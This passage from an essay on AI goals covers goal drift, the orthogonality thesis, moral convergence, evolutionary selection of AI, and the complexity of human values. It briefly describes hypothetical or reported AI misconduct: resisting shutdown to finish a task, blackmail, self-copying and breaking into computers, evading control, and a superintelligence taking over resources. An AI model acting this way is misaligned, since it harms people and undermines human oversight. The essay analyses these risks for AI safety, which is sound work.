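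Agents still favoured features of their first goal after the second stage of training, even when the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned to value the new feature less. This persistence would help preserve sound early values, but it would also make unsound ones harder to correct. However, the second stage changed only which object earned the reward. The world still consisted of coloured shapes in a maze, so the agents never had to work out what a red cross was in a world without shapes.

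*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave language models one goal for a share portfolio, such as high profits, and then exposed them to a competing one, such as low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a changed goal in 240 runs. Other models sometimes did, and when researchers had only switched the goal partway through, the models that drifted nearly always described a mixture of the two goals. Here too, the models' concepts of profit and emissions stayed the same.

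The 2026 blog post *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* is closer to the question. It uses prompting and fine-tuning of a language model to study the worry that models that keep learning after release might adjust their goals or values to fit new information. New facts can matter a great deal, but the machine of 1890 needed more than a new fact, because biochemistry had discarded the category its goal was about.

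A language model might also reach such a crisis by thinking about its instructions. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes a hypothetical assistant trained to clear up uncertainties in the goals users give it. The assistant's own top-level goals are uncertain too, and it might start clearing those up in the same way. If one of those goals was to protect life, the assistant would have to decide what that meant, perhaps in the middle of another task and without telling anyone.

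## The orthogonality thesis and the case for moral convergence

An assistant that starts to ask what its instruction to protect life means might end up with a better goal than the one its developers gave it. Many people expect something like this from a superintelligence. They think it would see that flooding farmland to grow algae was wrong, because it would know all of moral philosophy and could think about it harder than anyone. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the standard reason to doubt this.

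### What the thesis claims

According to Bostrom, intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". If they were the two perpendicular axes of a graph, more or less every point would represent an agent that could in principle exist. The thesis doesn't imply that all these agents are equally likely.

The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may have too little memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

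Intelligence, in the sense of skill at planning, doesn't require a sensible goal. Bostrom borrows an example from Parfit about a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather be in agony next Tuesday than have a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows that when Tuesday comes he will suffer like anyone else. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that question, because the man could still be excellent at planning. For example, he might find the best surgeon, negotiate a good price and book a painful operation for a Tuesday.

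The best-known illustration of the thesis is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose a superintelligent version runs a stationery factory. It improves the machines, then buys a steelworks, and eventually turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. It does this without hating anyone, and although it understands that paperclips are for holding paper together, this doesn't change its goal. Bostrom thinks a simple goal like this would be easier to give a machine than human values.

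The thesis draws partly on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. A woman who believes that the last bus leaves at eight will hurry only if she wants to catch it. If moral beliefs work the same way, a machine could learn every truth about right and wrong and have no motive to act on them. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be highly intelligent without having those beliefs. Or an intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire.

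### Three claims that share a name

People who discuss the thesis often run together three claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What would count against it | Argument about danger that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with harmful final goals is possible | A proof or a law of nature that rules it out | We can't assume that a system is good because it is intelligent |
| People could build one without special difficulty | A discovery that harmful goals are much harder to combine with high intelligence | A careless or malicious developer could produce one |
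| People are likely to build one | Evidence that ordinary development usually produces decent goals | Superintelligence will probably be a disaster |

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a strong form of the thesis that comes close to the claim about difficulty. It holds that the existence of an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. If an alien offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. A mind that simply wanted paperclips could presumably do the same reasoning without being paid. This makes the strong form plausible as a claim about which designs are possible, but engineers may find some designs far easier to reach than others.

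Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human flourishing. People often infer from this that a new superintelligence will almost certainly have a bad goal, which would follow if developers picked goals at random. Most ways of stacking ten thousand bricks don't make a house, but bricklayers who set out to build a house usually end up with one.

How reassuring this is depends on how closely developers can control the result. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, claims that a superintelligence could in principle have any final goal, and separately that current methods can in practice lead to an enormous variety of goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape. Only evidence about those methods can support the second claim.

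### Armstrong's argument for possibility

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong argues in detail that intelligent agents with strange goals are possible. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. He starts with an agent that could exist only in theory.

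1. A reward signal can represent any measurable goal. The agent gets a reward when it achieves the goal and none when it fails.
2. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, maximises whatever reward signal it receives about as well as any agent could.
3. So an extremely intelligent agent with any measurable goal is possible in theory.
4. Someone could ask an agent like AIXI to design a system that would run in our world and pursue the same goal as effectively as possible.
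5. If the design would work, such a system can exist in our world, even though its imaginary designer can't.

Conclusion: highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist.

Step 1 has a gap, because an agent that maximises a reward signal may care about the signal instead of the goal, like de Blanc's agent with the match under the thermometer. The gap may not help Armstrong's opponents much, since an agent that cares only about its signal is hardly moral.

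They do better to deny that the design would work. Perhaps any system clever enough to run a country would also see that its goal was worthless. Armstrong replies by listing what this denial involves. If no highly intelligent system could pursue a certain goal, then:

- a society that spent a million years and huge resources trying to design one would fail
- no programme of training and no course of evolution could produce one
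- a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve the goal itself, since a society can also count as an intelligent system

He finds the last of these especially hard to square with what we know about people. Societies have pursued conquest with great skill.

Armstrong's argument about AI systems of roughly human ability relies on the range of human motives. If developers could copy a human brain in software, they could copy a saint's or a serial killer's. They could extend the range further by building in a threat. A man with a gun to his head might work very hard at filing papers just to stay alive, and he would be no less intelligent. A single program could contain both the man and the gunman, and it would pursue whatever the gunman demanded.

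His best argument about superhuman systems involves an oracle, a superintelligence that answers questions accurately. Suppose a system of ordinary ability wants the country to have more algae but isn't clever enough to plan for it. It asks the oracle how much algae each of a thousand plans would produce, then carries out the plan that would produce the most. Together, the two make a superintelligence devoted to algae. Anyone who thinks such a superintelligence is impossible must hold that nobody could build the oracle. They could reply that a kind oracle might refuse to answer or might lie, but then they have to claim that every sufficiently good forecaster is kind, and it is hard to see why accurate forecasting would require kindness.

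Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for systems that people build. "Convergence" is the claim that all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the weaker claim that people could never build a superintelligence with certain large categories of goals. He thinks his arguments are stronger against convergence. If convergence were true, even builders who expected it and did everything to prevent it would fail. And if systems tend to end up with goals other than the ones their builders intended, it is unclear why they should all deviate in the same way.

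All these arguments could be correct even if most real superintelligences turned out to be decent, whether because their builders wanted that or because decent goals were easier to produce. Armstrong accepts that he hasn't proved the thesis for systems that people could build. For designers, he regards it mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

### Two meanings of intelligence

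In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for one kind of intelligence but deny that it supports fears of human extinction. They set out the usual argument for those fears in two steps.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

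Conclusion: superintelligent AI puts humanity's existence at risk.

They read "intelligence" in step 1 as general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and in step 2 as instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the steps, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't fix the argument. A chess program that plays better than any human may still be harmless, because it considers nothing beyond the board. It becomes dangerous only if it can take a wider view and notice, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. But a system that can take a wider view can presumably also ask whether winning is worth it. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve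 its chances. The usual argument assumes that this program would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, especially since people do reflect on their goals and change them.

Dung replies in the journal *Analysis* that the objection overlooks the difference between an ability and a motive. A superintelligence could reflect on its goals, write excellent ethics papers and correctly report what it ought to do. To change its final goal, it would also need a motive, and its present goal usually gives it a motive not to. In a summary of the article, Dung compares the superintelligence to a footballer who wants his team to win. Given what he wants now, it would be a mistake to stop wanting this, because he might then join the opposing team and his old team would be more likely to lose.

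Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, makes a similar point about a paperclip maximiser that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce. Häggström also describes a case in which it would switch. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

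These replies answer the charge that the argument depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. The argument needs a system that reasons well about the whole world, including ethics, but whose ethical conclusions don't change its goals, and one sense of "intelligence" is enough to describe that system.

The replies assume that the system has a fixed final goal by which it judges everything else. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow goal, Häggström answered that a system that did so would never really have had that goal. He later admitted that this is a little circular, because whether stable final goals are possible is part of the dispute. People often seem to lack such goals. A woman who gave up everything for the piano at twenty may stop caring about it at forty, without consulting a deeper goal that stayed the same.

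Dung offers two explanations of why a superintelligence might differ from people here. The first is that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. That seems doubtful, since some people have starved themselves to death for a cause. The second is that AI systems may work differently. In standard reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward they specify, and systems have become very good at collecting pointless rewards, such as by going round in circles in a video game. But Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, and how far the point applies to other kinds of training.

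### Whether moral knowledge would change what it wants

The paperclip maximiser keeps its goal because it has no other standard by which to judge it. The best case for moral convergence is that such a standard exists, independent of what anyone wants, and that a superintelligence would find it and care about it.

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. This is moral realism.
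2. A superintelligence would come to know these truths.
3. An agent that knows it morally ought to do something is sufficiently motivated to do it.

Conclusion: a superintelligence would act morally.

Häggström calls this combination a "tall order", but each part has some support. Most people think that torturing a child for fun would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. People have defended slavery with false beliefs and bad arguments, and a mind that made fewer mistakes might have rejected it sooner. Someone who realises that she is hurting a friend for no good reason usually feels some pull to stop. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features may depend on each other. If so, engineers might not be able to remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence.

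The historical evidence that intelligence brings moral insight is thin. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, and that most outstanding researchers left and spoke out against Hitler. Armstrong lists exceptions, such as the physicist Philipp Lenard. The regime also dismissed Jewish scientists and threatened their lives, so their departure is poor evidence for the claim.

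Gilbert Harman argued against moral realism in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). When a physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has passed, the best explanation of the trail includes a proton. When a passer-by sees boys set fire to a cat and thinks it is wrong, her upbringing and feelings explain her belief, whether or not there is also a moral fact. A superintelligence might explain everyone's moral beliefs this way and conclude that there are no moral facts. As Häggström points out, greater intelligence also makes a mind less likely to believe falsehoods. Realists can reply that numbers don't cause our beliefs about arithmetic either, and few people give up arithmetic for that reason, but this reply doesn't solve the problem of good*.

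Even if there are moral truths, intelligence may not be enough to find them. Careful thinking removes contradictions, but more than one moral outlook may be consistent. One system might start from the idea that only pleasure matters, and another from the idea that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. They might still disagree after a thousand years of improving their theories, because neither could test its theory the way an engineer can test a bridge. Mathematicians can settle most disputes by proof because they largely agree about where to start, while moral disputes are often about the starting points. A realist can answer that reasoning also lets us see new truths. Parfit's man, for example, might realise after some thought that pain is just as bad on a Tuesday.

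Language models give the realist limited help on this point. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we can't just assume a superintelligence would have a primitive grasp of morality, because language models consistently show high moral understanding. But the models learned from people's writing about right and wrong, so their success shows that a machine can learn what people think about morality, not that it can find moral truths for itself.

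The third premise depends on moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates the person who makes it. Dung argues that even if a strong version of this view is true, a superintelligence need not be moral. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice about right and wrong but have no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist can accept that such a person exists but would deny that he makes genuine moral judgements. Perhaps when he calls something wrong, he means only that other people call it wrong. Likewise, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. The internalist can deny that it ever judged killing to be wrong, but that wouldn't make the superintelligence any less dangerous.

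A believer in convergence might reply that such a system would lack knowledge that ordinary people have, and so wouldn't count as a superintelligence. But a system that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, and lacked only this knowledge, would be just as powerful whatever we called it. Weaker kinds of internalism support convergence even less. On some, moral judgements motivate only those who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and on many, a stronger motive can override them.

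Experts disagree about both realism and internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. The figure for internalism was 41 per cent. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

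### If the moral truth doesn't favour people

Even if all three premises are true and a superintelligence does what is morally right, people are safe only if morality leaves room for human flourishing. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about what would happen if hedonistic utilitarianism were true. On this theory, we ought to produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so it would replace us. It could do this without misunderstanding what we are or what we want, because it would be acting on the moral truth.

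Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and almost everything else, about a hundred billion galaxies, becomes hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible). But a superintelligence that had to follow hedonistic utilitarianism would have little reason to accept, because the Milky Way could also hold a great deal of hedonium. The compromise is realistic only if people can choose the system's goals, and full moral convergence would prevent that.

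Even if the moral truth didn't require anyone's extinction, it could still require heavy sacrifices. Suppose it requires complete impartiality between all beings that can suffer. The money for the baker's knee operation might save several children from blindness, or spare thousands of hens a life in cages. A superintelligence that always chose the greater benefit might close her shop, cancel the village fair and put everyone to work for those who were worse off. As long as others were suffering more, few villagers would have much time for lives of their own.

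Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it and add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. They doubt that we should call extinction a "risk" if it would be best. Dung similarly says that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. They may be right about what we ought to do, but if a superintelligence thought our extinction was best, its values would still rule out human flourishing.

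Many philosophers would take the hedonium case as a reason to reject hedonistic utilitarianism. A theory that requires melting down a village is probably wrong. If the moral truth includes individual rights, or gives special weight to the relationships people already have, convergence could protect us well. But a superintelligence might discount our judgement of the case because we stand to lose everything in it, just as we discount a slave owner's conviction that abolition is absurd.

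The case for safety through convergence therefore needs a fourth premise, that the moral truth leaves room for human flourishing. If each premise again gets 80 per cent, the case for safety gets about 41 per cent, like the argument for danger. The other 59 per cent is not the probability of disaster, because developers might give the system decent goals without help from moral truth.

### What this means for a system that someone builds

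Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing a system's final goal as something that may change as the system reflects, until it settles. The system could end up with almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is true, but with only one if full moral convergence is true. An intermediate possibility is that it might settle on one of a few goals, as a marble comes to rest in one of the dips in an uneven tray. Developers would then have less choice of goals, but they could try to find out which ones were good for people and start the system near one of those.

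Nobody knows how many different goals a superintelligence could stably hold. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios like the paperclip maximiser highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. If the two are closely connected, there may be far fewer such goals than the orthogonality thesis allows.

Suppose a company announces that its new system has earned the highest mark ever given in a moral philosophy exam, and offers to let it run the country's hospitals. The mark shows that the system can reason about ethics in ways the examiners approve of, but a professor who understands ethics and is unmoved by it would also have done well. A minister who accepted the offer because of the mark would be making the mistake Bostrom and Armstrong warn about. It would also be a mistake to refuse only because most possible goals are bad,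 since the company didn't choose the system's goals at random. To decide, she would need to know how the company trained the system and what it does when the right treatment for a patient conflicts with its other goals.

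## Whether values depend on being alive or on how a mind is selected

How the company trained its system matters even more if a mind's origins limit what it can want. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis accept that very strange minds are possible, but argue that the way minds come about makes most strange goals unlikely or unstable. Some of these critics argue from facts about living things, others from facts about learning or competition, and they predict very different futures.

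### Heylighen on life and value

Francis Heylighen's definition of life stressed a system's efforts to counter threats to its upkeep, and he explains value in a similar way in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He uses "values" to mean any systematic preference for some options over others. His argument about language models is roughly as follows.

1. A living system has to keep producing its own components (this is autopoiesis), or it dies.
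2. So some things are good for it and others bad, and natural selection has given organisms drives to seek the good ones and avoid the bad ones.
3. A language model produces answers, not its own components, and nobody selected it for its ability to survive.
4. So it has no goals of its own and works only towards goals that users give it.
5. It learned from human text, and absorbed human values along with human knowledge.

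Conclusion: a language model has no motive to dominate people, and the values that guide its answers are mostly ours.

Unlike a river that runs low, a thirsty animal will walk a long way to find water. Natural selection produced such behaviour by eliminating animals that did the wrong thing. An aversion to bitterness makes an animal spit out many poisonous berries before they can kill it. Donald Campbell, who founded the evolutionary study of knowledge, called this kind of mechanism a vicarious selector because it rejects a bad action in place of natural selection, before the animal dies. Some selectors work further ahead than others. Pain makes a walker pull back from a thorn bush, but if she sees the bush first, she can imagine the pain and go round it. People have many selectors, from taste and fear to social norms, and these often conflict. Heylighen thinks this makes people adaptable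 and keeps any one concern from dominating.

A language model has nothing comparable. If the power fails at a data centre, the staff restore it, and the model plays no part. Developers and customers favour systems that are useful to them, which in Heylighen's view makes AI submissive. He sees flattery as the danger, since a chatbot that agrees with a paranoid user can worsen the paranoia.

### The frame problem

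Heylighen argues that a system built to maximise paperclips, which someone could still fear after accepting all this about chatbots, couldn't cope with the real world because of the frame problem. He uses the term for the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter to a decision. No computer could check every possible game of chess or every possible 500-word answer. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

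Animals' values direct their attention to what is relevant. A language model narrows its options by choosing words that would plausibly come next in human writing, and Heylighen thinks plausible writing usually respects its readers' values. If someone asks it to design a paperclip factory, it will consider machines and materials but won't propose using villagers as raw material. A pure maximiser would have no such filter. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to plan for rust, termites, blackouts and sunspots, and each solution could cause new problems. Metal beams would keep out termites, for example, but might rust.

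A mind does need some way of telling what is relevant, but relevance depends on the goal. AlphaZero played chess better than any human. It didn't need to examine 10⁸⁸ sequences because it had learned which positions were promising, and what it learned served only the goal of winning. Similarly, a burglar can pay close attention to the dog, the alarm and the light upstairs without sharing the householder's values.

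A dangerous system also wouldn't need to find the best plan or remove every obstacle. People helped drive the dodo to extinction without planning to. And plausible actions in human writing aren't always decent. Heylighen gives an example in which an assistant tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail his boss with. He expects developers to prevent this by training systems to reject unethical actions. But if an assistant could come up with the blackmail, its sense of what was plausible hadn't filtered it out.

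The frame problem is still a reason to doubt that anyone could write down a single goal, attach it to a powerful planner and get a superintelligence. A system that learned from human text what is relevant will probably start with many human assumptions. This makes present methods less likely to produce a paperclip maximiser, but it remains possible.

### Goals without evolution

A trained system can act on goals that did not evolve. The agents that Brown and Young trained in mazes kept seeking the features of their first goal, although they had no bodies to maintain and nothing to fear from death. Heylighen would say that AI systems like these have acquired preferences, not inherent values. That difference may matter to whether a machine can suffer, which he also denies. It matters less to the people a machine could harm, because a machine without inherent values can still harm them.

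A goal given to a system from outside can also give it a reason to protect itself. If a hospital tells an AI agent to keep its records available until Friday, the agent has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off on Thursday. It only needs to understand that it can't do the job while it is off, which doesn't require a survival instinct. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (2022) makes the related point that even if intelligence is a matter of adaptation, a machine need not go through the exact processes by which living things adapt.

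Heylighen's argument is stronger as an explanation of why present models resemble us. But step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 unless self-maintenance is the only possible source of goals, and training seems to be another.

### Systems that maintain and copy themselves

If Heylighen is right about where values come from, making AI systems more like living things would make them more dangerous, as he accepts. Agents that survived by growing and reproducing independently could evolve values that conflict with ours, and they might compete with people for electricity.

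A single machine that repaired itself would need power and spare parts, and its builders might give it a drive to secure them. But natural selection could begin only once the machine made copies that differed from one another. The copies that were best at getting power and computers would then tend to spread, whatever else they valued.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels describe two ways AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people control which systems reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, the environment does. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), argue that AI development is much closer to breeding. Dan Hendrycks had pointed out that AI systems meet the standard conditions for natural selection (variation, heredity and unequal success in reproducing). Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions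 are minimal, since a dog breeder's kennel meets them too, and the breeder can select for docility. Still, they agree that superintelligent systems that "went feral" and reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger.

One reason to doubt the comparison with dogs is that developers want AI systems to become cleverer. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026) explains, thousands of years of breeding made farm animals easier to control, but selecting for intelligence could make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping. Imperfect control also favours systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. A system does not need to be very intelligent to do harm, just as the rabies virus manipulates mammals despite having no brain.

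Boudry has since argued that Müller and his co-authors overstate how near this danger is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites reports of AI systems that copied themselves without explicit instructions, and of others that broke into computers to do so. They concede that evolution did not cause this copying, but think the copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also point out that breeders, who can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, could easily miss a rare but catastrophic fault.

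Selection might favour people if an AI system's reproductive success depended on theirs. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) considers whether humans may be approaching another major step in evolution. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg think that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", as two kinds of microbe did when they merged to form complex cells. The idea is speculative. Even if it happened, selection would favour continuing the human line, which wouldn't necessarily make people's lives go well. Chickens have multiplied enormously because people breed them, but many live short lives in crowded sheds.

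### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, an AI theorist, also denies that values and knowledge can be cleanly separated, but she doesn't conclude that AI systems will share our values. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and what she calls diagonality, the claim that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She takes a position between the two, arguing that minds' values change as they become more intelligent but don't all end up the same.

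She gives several informal arguments, which fit together like this.

1. Agents of limited intelligence tend to have inconsistent preferences. A man who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit he started with.
2. More intelligent agents tend to notice such problems and change their preferences.
3. They also adopt better ontologies, and a goal that refers to the old one has to change or lose its meaning.
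4. They notice that cases they had valued differently are alike in the ways that matter, and adjust their values to fit.
5. But many different sets of values are consistent, and nothing in these changes favours just one of them.

Conclusion: values shift as understanding grows, without a guaranteed destination.

Taylor also uses some mathematics to question whether an agent's behaviour reveals separate beliefs and values at all. In standard decision theory, an agent compares actions by adding up, over every way *w* the world might be, the probability of *w* multiplied by the value of what the action would lead to:

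score of action *a* = sum over all *w* of P(*w*) × U(result of *a* in *w*)

Suppose one planner thinks the chance of a flood is one in five. Another thinks it is one in three, but puts half as much value on everything that happens if there is a flood. The second planner's score for any plan is five-sixths of the first planner's, so they rank all plans in the same order. No choice between plans would show which planner was which, though someone who designed both could still know what probability each one used. Taylor thinks values are unlikely to stay completely fixed, because beliefs change as an agent learns more. This argument is suggestive at best, and she considers it weaker than her argument about consistency.

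Her model of a mind that is neither fixed nor convergent is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Simple programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets it can. Some statements have no proof or disproof, and the algorithm could give these any of a range of probabilities, but it keeps adjusting them to fit its other probabilities. Values might likewise become more coherent over time without becoming the same for everyone.

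A designer could try to avoid the problem by storing the goal in a separate part of the program. Taylor replies that simple designs of this kind tend to fail given enough computing power, because some process inside the system develops aims of its own and takes over. Her examples are largely thought experiments, so they show that this could happen, not that it must. Dung's footballer example is a stronger objection, since an agent with a goal has a motive to resist changes to it. Taylor can agree that agents value consistency, but an agent can't simply refuse to reinterpret its goal if its new picture of the world no longer contains what the goal was about.

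Taylor compares the situation to steering a boat in a current. She guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off" from fully converging, but admits it isn't clear what question this answers. In a comment on her essay, Wei Dai points out that if superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of them acceptable to us, it matters as much as ever which ones people build. Developers would also have to predict how a system's values would drift. A system that starts out caring about the villagers might extend its concern to their cattle, which the villagers could probably live with, and later to the bacteria in their soil.

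### Land's argument from competition

The philosopher Nick Land thinks selection pushes the values of minds in one direction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) restates his argument for people who work on AI safety. It accepts that a paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, but argues that we shouldn't expect such a narrow goal to survive self-improvement and competition.

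1. Advanced AI systems will modify themselves and compete with one another in complicated environments.
2. To stay devoted to paperclips, a system must translate "paperclip" into each new theory of the world, go on caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptable.
3. All this uses up effort and opportunities.
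4. A rival that values intelligence and open options for their own sake avoids much of the cost.
5. So rivals of this kind tend to win.

Conclusion: if values converge on anything, they converge on the pursuit of greater intelligence.

The essay offers people as weak evidence. Evolution gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants built rockets and mapped the radiation left over from the early universe. But the essay admits that people who build rockets still want food and someone to love, so their new goals have mostly added to the old ones rather than replaced them.

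The obvious objection is that a paperclip maximiser could pursue knowledge and power for as long as it had rivals, and make the paperclips afterwards. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* replies that this arrangement might not survive reflection and repeated changes of ontology. That depends on how much effort it takes to translate the goal into each new ontology, which nobody has measured. A mind that could take over a steel industry might need very little effort to keep track of what counts as a paperclip.

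Competition may not favour intelligence either. One reader pointed out that ants are very successful, and that small programs that copied themselves quickly could beat cleverer ones through speed, numbers and variety. The author answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could destroy their environment if they were. That answer works for ants, but fast-changing programs could be much harder to get rid of.

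To its credit, the essay lists findings that would count against its view:

- increasingly capable models keep their literal training goals through major changes of ontology
- self-modifying systems protect the goals they started with, and don't drift towards wanting more options
- agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments
- reflection doesn't usually unsettle narrow goals in people or AI systems
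- one system locks in a narrow goal before competition can have any effect

Brown and Young's agents are slight evidence for persistence. But the agents' world never changed in kind, so this wasn't a test of the first prediction.

The last item is the most serious problem for Land. One system might get far enough ahead to disable every rival while it still wants only paperclips. Competition would have rewarded its speed and then ended. The essay calls this possibility "the real crux" and replies that the winner couldn't relax, because it would have to repair itself, control its own copies and watch for threats it couldn't fully foresee. That is a good reason to think the winner would have to stay intelligent, but a much weaker reason to think it would stop wanting paperclips, since it could do all this work in order to make more of them. Its copies might still change and compete with one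 another, but a system that foresaw this could limit how many copies it made.

### Where the arguments lead

Heylighen and Land both think selection shapes values, but Heylighen's AI systems last because people find them useful, while Land's last because they defeat their rivals. Heylighen's argument is therefore comforting only while people control which systems get copied. If people lost that control, his own theory would lead us to expect systems that compete with us for resources, though not necessarily ones that value intelligence for its own sake.

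The future Land describes has no more room for the village than a paperclip maximiser's would. A mind devoted to becoming more intelligent could use the river to cool its computers and the fields to build more of them, and it would need a separate reason to leave any space for the people. The 2026 essay does not claim that peaceful coexistence is likely. Taylor's view leaves more room to influence the outcome, because where a system ends up may depend partly on the values it starts with.

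None of the three expects intelligence by itself to make a machine care about people. Even on Heylighen's account, a language model has human values because it learned from human writing and from people's reactions to its answers. A superintelligence that learned in some other way might not have those values.

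## Why it is hard to specify what people care about

If a system doesn't gain human values by becoming intelligent, people have to put them there. The third premise of the argument for danger is that they could not do this reliably. The most direct method would be to write down what people care about and make that the system's goal, but nobody has managed to write it down.

Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, observes that people who first hear of the problem often propose a simple design they think will be enough. He believes the problem has a solution, but not a simple one, because no short description captures what people care about. This claim is called the **complexity of value**. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* puts it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. One line of code can print a million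 zeros, but a program that prints a million random digits has to be about as long as the digits. Human values aren't random, but they have many parts that don't follow from one another.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* uses William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods as evidence that what people care about is hard to specify. Most of the items need more detail to separate their valuable forms from worthless ones. Knowledge is on the list, for example, but few people would see much value in memorising the phone book. Arbital concedes that nobody can establish the claim for certain without first settling some questions about the nature of morality.

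In a comment in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one reader compares human values to the chess computer Deep Blue, which judged positions with a formula of 8,000 parts. Anyone who lost the formula could build another from the simple aim of winning. The reader suggests that our values may also serve a simple aim, such as reproduction, and that the details may not matter. Another reader replies that people care about the details themselves. Adoptive parents don't feel they have missed the point of being parents, although their child carries none of their genes.

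People also leave much of what they value unstated, because their listeners usually share it. A mother who asks a babysitter to keep the children quiet until nine doesn't add that sleeping pills are forbidden. Even lawyers, who try to be explicit, write contracts with gaps that courts and custom fill.

People also don't know in advance which of their values they will need to spell out in an instruction. *Value is complex and fragile* cites Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that brings about whatever outcome its owner describes. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he wishes for her to be far away from it. The gas main explodes and throws her body across the street. He hadn't thought to specify that she should still be alive, because a firefighter would have known that without being told.

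### "Protect life" as an instruction

An official tells a superintelligence to protect life, and its engineers have to supply the definition. They try three.

Under the first definition, anything that metabolises and maintains itself is alive, and the system keeps as many organisms alive as it can. A girl in the village has pneumonia. The system locks the pharmacy because antibiotics would kill billions of bacteria to save one organism, and the engineers never told it that a child matters more than bacteria.

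The second definition is NASA's, which is based on Darwinian evolution. The system tries to keep populations varied and natural selection strong. Medicine weakens selection by letting people with bad hearts live to have children, so the system closes the hospital. It also prefers short generations and places no value on grandparents. The villagers care about each person, not only about that person's line of descent.

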